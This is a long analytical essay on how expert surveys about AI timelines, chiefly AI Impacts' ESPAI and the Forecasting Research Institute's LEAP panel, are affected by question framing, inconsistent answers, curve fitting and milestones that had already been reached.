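This stability addresses only part of the concern raised by the study of the public. Researchers gave similar answers when the ESPAI changed its description of the catastrophe, but every version asked for a percentage and none gave examples of rare events. The survey therefore doesn't establish whether a researcher who writes 5% would write "1 in 20" if asked for odds after reading examples such as lightning strikes.

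### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Rewording can also turn one question into another without anyone noticing, as happened with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. The institute asked panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Their answers were forecasts of a vote, but the institute first reported them as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

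Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal then took up the argument and worked through what respondents would have had to calculate. Let p be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it otherwise. The average share the respondent should expect is

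p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With numbers like titotal's, where p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%, the expected share is 36%, so someone who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer 36%. The expected share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the panel will be unanimous and right.

Even 36% is the best answer only under some scoring rules. The institute scores forecasts by squared error, which rewards predicting the average outcome. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the share the respondent thinks most likely. Few people would work this out during a survey. Long descriptions of the three scenarios also followed the question. The full text ran to three and a half pages and ended without repeating the question. One of the forecasters, David Mathers, acknowledged that he had thought the question was about the chance that a scenario would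 get the most votes.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that a vote in 2030 can be scored, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also argued that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's, and that other evidence supported the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report was still valid, but recommended asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored. The correction couldn't establish what respondents had meant, since some had probably given a probability and others a share of votes.

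Bouchard also criticised the slow scenario for including a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Offering this as the lowest option might lead people to expect more from AI. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers progress below the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. Another defender noted that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, which would be surprising if they found it very ambitious. Bouchard replied, convincingly, that the wording itself might have produced the low figure. Only a second version, given to a random group, could show how much the scenarios influenced people. The same author said that LEAP was running tests of framing and would publish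 more about them.

### Changes that move answers and changes that don't

A coherent respondent changes a forecast when the event changes, but not when only the form of the answer does. In these surveys, the form has often affected forecasts more than the event has. Asking for probabilities instead of years doubles the forecast time to HLMI, and asking the public for odds, with examples of rare events, lowers their estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Both changes affect the numbers that respondents see or have to give.

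Small additions to the text seem to affect answers much less. In 2023, ESPAI asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half the respondents saw four examples of such research, and the other half saw a fifth as well, about measuring and reducing bias. Among 1,329 people, the difference between the two groups was negligible. A large difference was unlikely, since the first four examples had already explained the term and the answer scale had only five steps, from "much less" to "much more".

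Some changes to what a question asks may also affect forecasts too little. The definition that Zhang and colleagues used in 2019 was easier to meet than ESPAI's, because it required more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of all of them and compared machines with the median worker. This should have produced an earlier date, but the new respondents' 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey when the researchers analysed both in the same way. The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and opinions may have shifted between the surveys. Forty-nine people answered the original HLMI question in both years, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a group that small could have moved that far by chance. Respondents may well have thought about human-level AI in general both times, without paying much attention to the threshold.

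Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" is the exception, since it moved the forecast date by about 70 years without changing the form of the answer. The change also came with a series of questions about particular jobs, so those questions may have caused the shift instead of the word.

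## What differences between random groups show about individual respondents

AI Impacts asked different people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Because software assigned the questions at random, the two groups should hold much the same opinions, so their answers give some evidence of what individuals would have said to both questions. If respondents had chosen which question to answer, the gap between the forecasts, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, could simply have reflected disagreement between researchers, with nobody contradicting themselves. Random assignment makes that explanation much weaker.

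### The answer each person did not give

Suppose every respondent has two dates, the one they would give if asked about HLMI and the one they would give if asked about FAOL. The survey records only one of them. Statisticians reason about drug trials in the same way, supposing that each patient has an outcome with the drug and an outcome without it, only one of which can be observed in the trial.

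The unseen date is whatever the person would have typed if the software had sent them the other question. It doesn't have to be a settled opinion. Adamczewski mentions that purists might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable" because it depends so much on the framing, but the argument works even if they are right.

If HLMI entails FAOL, a coherent person expects FAOL no later than HLMI. If all respondents were coherent in this way, everyone who expected HLMI by 2050 would also expect FAOL by then, so at least as many people would expect FAOL by 2050 as HLMI. The same holds for every other year. Two random groups should also show this order, apart from chance differences. ESPAI's groups show the reverse, so some respondents must expect FAOL later than HLMI.

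### What means and medians preserve

Researchers usually compare means or medians, and both preserve an order that every respondent shares. If nobody dates FAOL later than HLMI, the mean FAOL date can't be later than the mean HLMI date. Likewise, if everyone thinks FAOL is at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, the mean probability of FAOL is at least as high too, so the aggregate FAOL curve never falls below the HLMI curve. The median also preserves the order. At least half the group dates HLMI no later than the median HLMI date, and those people must date FAOL by then too, so the median FAOL date can't be later.

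A reversed order therefore shows that at least one person's answers conflict, but the distance between two averages is weak evidence of how many people's do. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports median answers of 40 years for an even chance of HLMI and 90 years for an even chance of FAOL. One person with conflicting answers could produce that result. For example, if 50 of 101 people would answer 10 years to both questions, 50 would answer 90 years to both, and one would answer 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL, the medians would be 40 and 90.

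A few people's answers can affect the mean of the dates even more. In 2023 the mean answer for an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, because the organisers enter "never" as 100 million years. Three such answers in a group of about 390 are enough to produce a mean that large.

Medians also may not add up to the same total as each person's answers. Suppose three people divide 100% among three outcomes, and each gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the others. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. The mean for every outcome is about 33.3%, and the means add up to 100%.

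This happens in ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of HLMI, where each person's five probabilities had to add up to 100%. The medians that Grace and colleagues report for academics are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which total only 75% even though nobody contradicted themselves. Medians can be used to check whether respondents rated one event as less likely than another that entails it, but comparing a whole with the sum of its parts requires means.

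### The smallest share of people whose answers conflict

The spread of the answers shows how many people must have conflicting dates. Let F_HLMI(t) be the share of people who would date HLMI no later than year t, and F_FAOL(t) the share who would date FAOL no later than year t. Some of those who would date HLMI by year t would also date FAOL by then, but their share can't be greater than F_FAOL(t). Everyone else who would date HLMI by year t would date FAOL later than that, which is a conflict. So for any year t,

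share of people with conflicting dates ≥ F_HLMI(t) − F_FAOL(t).

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 50 would predict HLMI by 2050 and 15 would predict FAOL by 2050. Even if all 15 are among the 50, the other 35 would predict HLMI by 2050 but FAOL only later, so at least 35% of the group would contradict themselves.

The best published figures for real shares come from Adamczewski's tables of the raw 2023 answers, which list the 15th percentile, the median and the 85th percentile for each question. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts, reports results from the more recent 2024 round. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities framing, the 85th percentile for an even chance of HLMI was 50 years, so at least 85% of people answered 50 years or less. The median for FAOL was 70 years, so at least half answered 70 years or more. If 85% of people would give the first answer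 and 50% the second, at least 35% would give both.

The same reasoning works for two other questions in the survey:

| Question | HLMI answers | FAOL answers | People who would give both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | At least 85% gave 50 or less | At least 50% gave 70 or more | At least 35% |
| Years until a 10% chance | At least 85% gave 20 or less | At least 50% gave 40 or more | At least 35% |
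| Chance within 20 years | At least 85% gave 4% or more | At least 50% gave 2% or less | At least 35% |

The results are identical because each uses the 85th and 50th percentiles, which add up to 35 more than 100. The method fails for the 90% chance because the 85th percentile for HLMI and the median for FAOL are both 100 years, and someone who gave that answer to both questions would be coherent. AI Impacts has released the anonymised responses, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so anyone can calculate the difference for every year, and the largest may well be above 35%.

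### Why the true share is probably higher

The share of respondents with conflicting forecasts would be as low as 35% only if many of the people who expect HLMI soonest were among those who expect FAOL latest, while people with late HLMI dates gave FAOL fairly early ones. More likely, people who expect one early also expect the other early, as respondents who had studied in Asia seem to. If people kept the same rank on both questions, so that the person with the median HLMI date also had the median FAOL date, almost everyone's forecasts would conflict, because the FAOL answers are later at all three percentiles.

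The mean probabilities also suggest that most people had conflicting answers. The average chance within 20 years was 22.4 percentage points higher for HLMI than for FAOL. If only 35% of people had conflicting answers, those people would have to rate HLMI at least 64 points more likely than FAOL on average (22.4 divided by 0.35). Since the median chance for HLMI was only 30%, conflicts that large in a third of the group seem unlikely, and smaller conflicts in most of the group would fit the figures better.

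These figures don't show which respondents hold contradictory views. A researcher who put HLMI 10 years away might be one of them, or might have consistently put FAOL 8 years away if asked. The figures also don't show how people would answer if they saw both questions together. Some would presumably notice the contradiction and change one of their answers.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation depends most on the entailment. If respondents read "task" narrowly, the entailment does not hold, and the 35% may include people whose answers were consistent.

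The disruption clause in the HLMI question could also reconcile the answers of some people counted in the table. Someone who expects HLMI in 50 years if all goes well could consistently expect FAOL in 70 years because they fear a war. But the clause probably doesn't reconcile most people's answers, because few researchers can think a disruption is as likely as the average answers would require.

Randomisation makes the groups similar when the survey begins, but people can still drop out of one group more than the other. Suppose that a tenth of the FAOL group skipped the question, which is about the highest skip rate for any question in the survey, and that all of them would have given an early date. The share with early FAOL dates would then be at most 55% instead of 50%, and the minimum share of conflicting answers would fall from 35% to 30%. Chance differences between groups of this size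 could lower that minimum by another five or six points, which would still leave a substantial minority with conflicting answers.

The occupation questions that came before FAOL are a bigger problem. If they made people more cautious, those people might also have given a later date for HLMI, had anyone asked them at that point. Their two dates would then agree at any one moment, but both would be later after they had considered particular jobs. This shift would still make it hard to know what researchers expect, but people can change their minds in response to a questionnaire without being incoherent.

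### Incoherent people in a coherent group

Matching forecasts from two random groups don't show that individual respondents are coherent. For example, 100 people could give HLMI dates of 2031, 2032 and so on up to 2130. The first 99 could each put FAOL one year after HLMI, which is incoherent, and the last could put FAOL in 2031. The FAOL dates would then also run from 2031 to 2130, with one person for each year, so the two groups' curves would be identical.

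Real opinions won't be arranged so neatly, but inconsistent answers can still partly cancel out. If some people put FAOL too late and others put it much earlier than HLMI, the averages can end up in the right order. When two framings describe the same event, any difference between a person's two answers is a mistake, but one person's mistake can cancel out another's in the opposite direction. ESPAI's aggregate dates for folding laundry and most other tasks come before HLMI, as they should, but this doesn't show that each respondent would have put them in that order. Similar answers to the survey's differently worded questions about extinction don't show that individuals were consistent either.

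### Separate groups or the same person

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether it is fairer to test people's reasoning by comparing separate groups or by comparing the same people's answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did both in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which tested whether people judge a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone. In their indirect tests, separate groups judged the combination and the single event. In their direct tests, the same people judged both, and some versions made the logical connection between the two hard to miss.

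Kahneman later defended comparisons between groups, arguing that people usually face questions one at a time. Someone who sees both versions gets a hint about what the experimenter is testing and may adjust the second answer to fit the first. Their consistency would then show that they know the rule, but not that they follow it without a reminder.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum criticized such comparisons in *How to Show That 9 > 221* (1999). He asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is and another to rate 221. The first group gave higher ratings on average, although nobody believes that 9 is larger than 221. The two groups probably used the rating scale differently, because 9 brings to mind other small numbers, among which it is large, while 221 brings to mind numbers in the hundreds, among which it is small.

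ESPAI's answers are less exposed to this problem because respondents give them in years and percentages, and 20 years is the same length of time in every question. Its questions are more exposed because "every task" and "all occupations" may bring different examples to mind, as Birnbaum's two numbers did.

Comparing random groups may also be unfair to individual respondents, because the rules of probability apply to one person's beliefs at one time, and the comparison faults people for an answer they never gave. A fair test of whether AI researchers can reason consistently would show each of them both questions. But newspapers and governments use dates from researchers who saw only one question, and the comparison between groups is a more relevant test of those dates. If a similar question would have produced a date decades later, the original date is a poor guide to planning, even if the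 researcher would have corrected it after seeing the other question.

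## Contradictions within one respondent's answers

No ESPAI respondent forecast the timing of both HLMI and FAOL, but each person answered several other timing questions, and some of those answers can conflict. Finding these conflicts doesn't require guessing what someone in another group would have said.

### Probabilities that fall as time passes

The simplest contradiction occurs within a single answer, when a respondent gives a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later year than by an earlier one. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed 555 of 17,793 timing answers for this reason. The removed answers came from 206 of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions.

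That is 3% of the answers and 7% of the people, but the rate is probably about twice as high in the fixed-years framing, where people typed in probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people could make the equivalent mistake only by giving, say, a shorter time for a 90% chance than for a 50% chance. The organisers' rule covered both framings, and they don't report how many removed answers came from each. But they describe the removed answers as "descending" probabilities, which suggests that most came from the fixed-years framing.

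Two other surveys had the same problem. In 2022, the organisers removed 92 answers from 38 people. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 of the 310 people who answered their forecasting questions.

| Survey | People | People with falling probabilities | Share of everyone | Share of the fixed-years half, if all were in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 310 | 12 | 4% | 8% |
| 2022 | 711 | 38 | 5% | 11% |
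| 2023 | 2,752 | 206 | 7% | 15% |

For 2023, using the paper's other count of 196 people would change the last figure to 14%. People in 2019 also had fewer chances to contradict themselves, because each gave dates for only HLMI and three narrower milestones, while people in 2023 gave an average of six or seven timing answers each.

### Misreading the question

Many of these people probably misread the question. Someone might think the three periods are separate, covering the first ten years, the next ten, and the thirty after that. For a milestone they expect soon, they might then write 50%, 30% and 20%. Under their reading, this answer is coherent and means a 50% chance within 10 years, 80% within 20 and certainty within 50.

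Grace and colleagues suspected something like this, so if a person had given falling probabilities to one question, they also removed that person's answers to other questions when the three probabilities added up to 100%. This removed another 117 answers from 67 people, although the paper elsewhere gives the number of people as 7.

The form may have contributed to the mistake. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, the introduction to the occupation questions uses the phrase "within the next 10 years", but the boxes are labelled "% chance in 10 years", "% chance in 20 years" and so on. The task questions also follow one that requires respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, and some may have continued to do so.

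Another part of the 2023 survey gives this explanation some support. About 580 people, by the counts on AI Impacts' results page, estimated the chance of a dramatic change within two years of HLMI and within thirty years of it. As in the timing questions, the second figure can't be lower than the first, but here both answer boxes begin with the word "within". Grace and colleagues excluded no answers to these questions and say that nobody gave an invalid one. If people had made the error as often as in the timing questions, roughly 20 to 35 of them would have given a lower second figure. The comparison is only suggestive, because the organisers don't say whether they checked these answers for this error.

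A few of the answers that give HLMI a lower probability at a later date may not be mistakes. The question asks how likely it is that HLMI "exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who thinks governments might let HLMI be built and later dismantle it could consistently give a lower figure for 40 years than for 20.

### What removing the answers does

Removing answers with falling probabilities catches only some of the respondents who misread the question. If someone expects a milestone soon and writes 50%, 30% and 20%, meaning the chance in each separate period, the answer is removed. Someone who misreads the question the same way but expects the milestone later might write 20%, 30% and 50%. Because these figures rise, the answer stays in unless the same person gave falling probabilities elsewhere. It then enters the published curve as a 50% chance within 50 years, although the person meant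 100%.

Both effects make the fixed-years forecasts later than respondents intended, so they may explain part of the difference between the two framings. The removed answers probably explain only a small part. There were 672 of them, at most about 8% of the answers in the fixed-years half. If the organisers removed HLMI answers at that rate, and everyone affected had meant an 80% chance within 20 years, restoring them would raise the average from 35% to 38%, whereas the framings differ by about 20 percentage points. Respondents who misread the question but whose answers happened to rise could account for more of the difference, but nobody knows how many there were.

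The removal also applied only to individual answers. The 206 people lost about three answers each, roughly half of what an average respondent gave. Their other answers went into the published curves, although some of those answers may reflect the same misreading.

When a respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing typed 2033 instead of 10 years, the organisers could correct the answer by subtracting the year of the survey. Probabilities that fall for later dates, such as 40%, 30% and 20%, are harder to correct because they could come from a misreading, a typing error or real confusion.

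### The last occupation and all occupations

Everyone in the FAOL group had also been asked to predict a date for a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable. FAOL includes that job, so it can't come before the job is automatable, but it can come later because some other job may turn out to be harder to automate.

AI Impacts published the median answers from 2016:

| | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% chance | Years until 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
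|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |

Two of the six comparisons are in the wrong order. The median forecast gave FAOL an even chance in 90 years but the last occupation an even chance in 100, and the chance within 20 years was very slightly higher for FAOL. If exactly the same people answered both questions, at least one of them must have contradicted themselves, because if everyone had put FAOL no earlier than the last occupation, the median for FAOL would be no earlier either.

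But respondents could skip questions, and the groups were small. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so each median comes from about 50 answers. If a few people with very late dates for the last occupation skipped FAOL, the FAOL median would fall without anyone having contradicted themselves. Even one person might be enough. Few people would type "90 years", so if the number of answers was even, a median of 90 could be the midpoint between middle answers of 80 and 100. One more answer of 100 years or above would then have raised the median to 100.

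A very literal reader might also put FAOL slightly earlier, because its definition requires only that the machines "could be built", but that would hardly explain a difference of ten years.

The 2016 medians are therefore weak evidence of contradiction. The two sets of answers mostly agree closely, as they would if respondents had assumed that the job they named would be the last to be automated and repeated its date. By contrast, the separate groups that dated HLMI and FAOL in the same survey differed by 50 years at the median. People may be much more consistent when they can see the related question.

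The 2022 and 2023 rounds don't settle the matter, because neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski gives a date for the last occupation in either year. The published change between those years shows FAOL moving earlier by about six years more than the last occupation, but the margins of error are far too wide to show whether the order changed.

### Contradictions that nobody seems to have counted

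The public 2023 data would allow much better tests. About 1,700 people gave a date for HLMI, and nearly all of them should also have given dates for four tasks that HLMI would be able to do. That makes close to 7,000 pairs of dates to compare. In most pairs, the task is expected so early that few people are likely to have put it after HLMI. Harder tasks would be more revealing, and roughly 150 people should have given dates for both HLMI and the task of running a machine-learning study and writing it up.

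Grace and colleagues, Adamczewski, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people gave a later date for a part than for the whole, and such a count may never have been published. The answers from the separate HLMI and FAOL groups imply only that at least about a third of researchers contradict themselves in this way.

Zhang and colleagues compared 782 forecasts of narrower milestones from 266 people with the same people's dates for human-level AI, and found no clear relationship. People who expected human-level AI to take twice as long as others did expected the narrower milestones to take only about 5% longer, with a margin of error from 16% shorter to 31% longer.

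This is coherent, since AI can learn to do narrow tasks long before it reaches human level. But if researchers derive all their dates from a general view of how fast AI is advancing, it is surprising. They may instead consider each question largely on its own, which would make contradictions between answers easy to miss.

### Dates calculated from rates of progress

ESPAI also allows people's forecasts to be compared with the timelines implied by their views of past progress in their own area. The median projection from past progress was 19 years to human-level performance, while the direct forecasts were 24 years for an even chance of HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The method comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that it gave much later dates than asking people directly.

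One person could consistently hold both the projection and the FAOL forecast, even though the typical area would reach human level 74 years before machines could do every job. Full automation cannot happen until the slowest area it depends on reaches human level, and half the areas take longer than the median. By this reasoning, the HLMI forecast is harder to reconcile with the projection, because it leaves the slower half only about five years to reach human level. The two are still compatible, since some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and machines might learn to do every task by other methods.

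The progress question also uses a different standard, "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area", while HLMI and FAOL require machines to be better and cheaper than people.

Respondents never stated the projected date, either. It follows from their answers only if progress continues at the same speed, and 60% of them said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. Suppose an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years. At constant speed, the rest would take 15 more years. If progress was twice as fast in the second half of those five years and continued at that speed, the rest would take about 11 years. The last part of the distance might also be the hardest, which would make the projection too short.

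The 19 years may also need correcting. The paper's formula divides the time a person has worked in the area by the fraction covered, which gives the time from when they started, not from 2023. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If the organisers didn't subtract the time already worked, the projection from 2023 would be closer to 14 years, which is further from both forecasts. The comparison would still show a tension between people's views rather than a breach of the rules of probability.

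### The same people three years later

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and 84 responded. Of these, 49 answered the same question in the same framing both times, and their combined date for HLMI was 14 years later in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 one.

The results differed between the two framings. Among the 22 people in the fixed-years framing, the average chance of HLMI within 20 years fell from 21% in 2016 to 11% in 2019, although the 20-year period ended three years later in the second survey. The average chance within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%. A test of all their answers suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the shift (p = 0.03). The 27 people in the fixed-probabilities framing showed no clear change (p = 0.86), though their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved a few years earlier.

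In the fixed-probabilities group, the mean time to a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 453 years to 125, so at least one person must have brought their date forward by 328 years or more.

Both groups had seen the same three years of new results in AI, so if those results had changed opinion generally, the change should have appeared in both framings. The difference may be chance, given how few people took part. Many respondents may also have had no settled date in mind and worked out a new one each time. Asking people again after a few weeks, when little had happened in AI, would separate unstable answers from real changes of mind much better than asking again after three years.

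In 2022, AI Impacts tried to extend the panel by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and giving them questions they had answered before. Its report on that round contains no results comparing their old and new answers.

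## Milestones forecast years ahead after they had been reached

When two of a person's answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Some ESPAI answers can be checked against events, because the survey asks when AI will manage tasks that it had arguably managed already. In 2019, an AI called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. In 2022, the median respondent expected that AI wouldn't play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

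Grace and colleagues knew that some of the tasks were out of date, but they kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Katja Grace wanted the 2022 survey to match the 2016 one exactly so that the answers would be comparable.

### Six tasks and the systems that may have done them

Alexander dated the achievement of each of the 32 tasks from 2016 as well as he could, with some help from judges. Levermore (2023) went through the same list separately and decided which tasks AI had done by February 2023. For six of them, their verdicts compare with the 2022 forecasts as follows:

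| Task, in the survey's words | Median date in the 2022 survey | Year achieved, according to Alexander | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2025 | 2021 | Yes |
| Write a high-school history essay good enough to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2025 | 2023 | No |
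| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2027 | 2019 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" as well as a typical person | 2027 | 2022 in one table, not yet in another | Yes |
| "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | 2027 | Not yet | No |
| Answer easily googled factoid questions "better than an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)" | 2026–27 | 2022 | Yes |

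Poker is the clearest case. All three judges agreed that Pluribus had met the milestone. Pluribus played with chip stacks reset before each hand, whereas tournament stacks grow and shrink, which changes the best strategy. A sceptic could object to this difference, but amateurs have won the event, so "well enough to win" is not an especially high bar.

Whether AI had already done the Python task is debatable. OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code from written instructions, in 2021. But in the survey question, the system is "given only" a specification of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. Codex had learned from a huge amount of public code, which surely included quicksort. A respondent who thought the system had to work out the algorithm from the examples could reasonably say that no AI had done this.

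ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, is the main candidate for having reached the essay and factoid milestones. The factoid task requires the system to have found its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT could not search when it launched, and it often gave made-up answers. The case for the essay was strong by the time of the 2023 survey. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March and reported that it got the top mark in Advanced Placement US history, a high-school exam that includes essays. Software that detects AI writing might still have flagged such an essay, but the survey mentions only plagiarism.

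OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, a few weeks after that year's survey closed, is the system most likely to have met the transcription milestone. Microsoft had reported matching professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls as early as 2016, but phone calls are an easier test than varied accents in a noisy room. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 Atari games in a widely used set. Neither Alexander nor Levermore counted the Atari task as done, perhaps because "all Atari games" includes many outside that set.

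Forecasters in 2023 still put these tasks in the future. In Grace and colleagues' chart of the aggregate dates, simple Python code has the earliest date, about 2025, followed by the history essay.

### Why the answer should be close to zero years

ESPAI counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could build a system for it within a year, so the correct forecast is zero years if such a system already exists.

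The definition also weakens several of the objections above. Pluribus had never entered a tournament, but a respondent who thought World Series poker was not yet feasible in 2022 had to believe that no leading lab could adapt a system like Pluribus to tournaments within a year.

Some tasks were feasible before anyone outside a lab could know it. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT, released a few months after the 2022 survey closed, met five more milestones. OpenAI must therefore have been able to build such a system within a year while the survey was open, but respondents' median forecasts for those five tasks were four to ten years away. Respondents could not be expected to know about an unreleased product, but they could have given more weight to the chance that one existed.

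A respondent can answer zero years without being certain that AI can already do the task. Suppose someone is 60% sure that Pluribus meets the poker milestone. They should answer zero years for both the 10% and 50% chances, because 60% exceeds both. Only their date for a 90% chance lies in the future. Someone with consistent beliefs who answers five years for the 50% chance must think AI probably can't yet play well enough.

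### Ignorance, strict reading and doubt

The simplest explanation is that respondents hadn't heard of the result. AI is a large field, and the software chose each person's four tasks at random, so many of those asked about poker probably worked on something else. A specialist in medical imaging, for example, might well have missed Pluribus.

But ignorance can't explain the 2023 forecasts for the essay, because by October of that year almost every AI researcher must have known that ChatGPT could write school essays. In Grace and colleagues' comparison of the two surveys, which leaves out the most extreme answers, the average forecast of the time until AI had an even chance of being able to write the essay fell by only 1.2 years. About 14 months had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had barely moved. The margin of error is wide, from 0.2 years longer to 2.7 years shorter. The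 forecast for answering open-ended factual questions, which ChatGPT had also made familiar, fell by 2.3 years.

People who know about a system may read the task more strictly than its text requires. They might take "high grades" to mean the best essay in the class, and "better than an expert" to mean never making a silly mistake. Such readings aren't necessarily wrong, since the two graders of the list also disagreed about the essay. Strict reading explains the Python forecasts well, because that task's text allows a harder version, but it doesn't explain the poker forecasts well.

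Respondents may also accept the plain meaning of the task but doubt the evidence that a system has done it. Labs choose which results to publish, and a system that matches people on a benchmark may do worse on ordinary recordings or unfamiliar games. In the fixed-probabilities framing, someone who gives a published result a 30% chance of being good enough should answer zero years for the 10% chance and a later date for the 50% chance. Someone who has never heard of the result, or who thinks the task requires much more, will usually give a later date for both. Alexander mentions that a few respondents answered zero, which suggests that the first pattern was rare, but he doesn't say which of the three boxes he means. It could be counted in the public data.

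A question about when AI will do something implies that AI hasn't done it yet, so respondents who knew about Pluribus may also have assumed that they had misunderstood and that the question was about something harder. Alexander tests this idea using the five tasks that ChatGPT did soon after the survey. No public system had done them when the survey was taken, so the questions weren't misleading, but respondents still put the tasks years away.

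This shows that respondents were poor at recognising what was about to happen, but it does not explain why they misjudged what had already happened. Comparing finished and unfinished tasks is more informative. Alexander counts three tasks as done before the 2022 survey: writing simple Python code, playing poker, and sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes. Respondents' median forecasts put these three, five and three years away. The earliest median forecast, two years away, was for beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI still had not done when Alexander wrote. If most respondents had known that the three tasks were finished, those tasks would have had the earliest dates by far.

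### No box for "already done"

AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire has no "already feasible" option for any task, which makes it hard for respondents to report that a milestone has been reached. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents type three numbers of years, so they can enter zero if they think of it. In the fixed-years framing, they can only give the chances for 10, 20 and 50 years from now. Someone who is sure that AI has already done the task would enter 100% three times, and so would someone who is sure that AI will do it in nine years.

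Some of the task descriptions were also out of date. The one about recognising an object from a single picture cites a 2015 paper and says that deep networks "currently" tend to need hundreds of examples. An Atari task gives as context a 2015 result in which a system beat professional testers on 47% of games. Grace and colleagues kept both notes in 2023. A respondent who had not followed Atari research might reasonably have assumed that the 2015 result was still the state of the art.

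The curve fitting adds a further problem. A cumulative gamma curve always starts at zero today, so it can't represent a belief that a task is already feasible. It has to spread that probability over the future, and the fixed-years answers say nothing about how to spread it over the first ten years. The following examples show what can happen:

| What the respondent believes | Answers for 10, 20 and 50 years | A gamma curve that fits | When the curve reaches 50% |
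|---|---|---|---|
| The task is certainly done | 100%, 100%, 100% | Shape 1, scale 1 year | After 8 months |
| The task is certainly done | 100%, 100%, 100% | Shape 20, scale 3 months | After 4.9 years |
| The task is 60% likely to be done | 70%, 80%, 95% | Shape 0.3, scale 40 years | After about 3 years |

The first two curves both exceed 99.9% by the tenth year, so the answers give almost no reason to prefer either. Details such as where the fitting software starts its search determine which one enters the published forecast.

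In the third example, the respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that AI has already done the task. If it hasn't, they think there is a 25% chance that it will within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 87.5% within 50. Their overall chance for 10 years is therefore 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 70%, and the same calculation gives 80% for 20 years and 95% for 50. The gamma curve fits these closely, at 70%, 81% and 94%, but it puts the respondent's 50% date about three years in the future, when that date has already passed.

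Answers of zero years in the fixed-probabilities framing may also cause problems. Adamczewski explains that the organisers choose the curve with the smallest squared differences between its probabilities and the respondent's. If someone answers zero years for all three probabilities, every gamma curve gives 0% at zero years, so every curve fits equally badly and the answer gives no basis for choosing one. The organisers may have replaced the zeros with small numbers before fitting, but Grace and colleagues don't mention doing so, or list zero among the kinds of answer they excluded.

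The curves can therefore turn a well-informed answer into a forecast several years ahead, and they may partly explain why the 2023 aggregate date for Python code was about 2025. They can't explain the 2022 dates in the table of six tasks, which seem to be medians taken directly from the numbers of years that people typed in. The median of five years for poker, for example, would come from typed answers such as "5". Alexander's 2016 dates match the medians that Levermore lists for the fixed-probabilities framing, and Alexander presumably took the 2022 dates from the same framing.

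Adamczewski's flexible curves hardly changed the aggregate forecasts. But he concentrated on HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations, none of which many respondents would have said machines could already do. The choice of curve matters most when much of a respondent's probability falls before the first date in the question.

### Forecasts that events overtook

A forecast can also look out of date because AI advanced just after someone made it. In late 2024, AI Digest (2025) asked people to predict the best score that AI would achieve by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. The record was 2%. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement.

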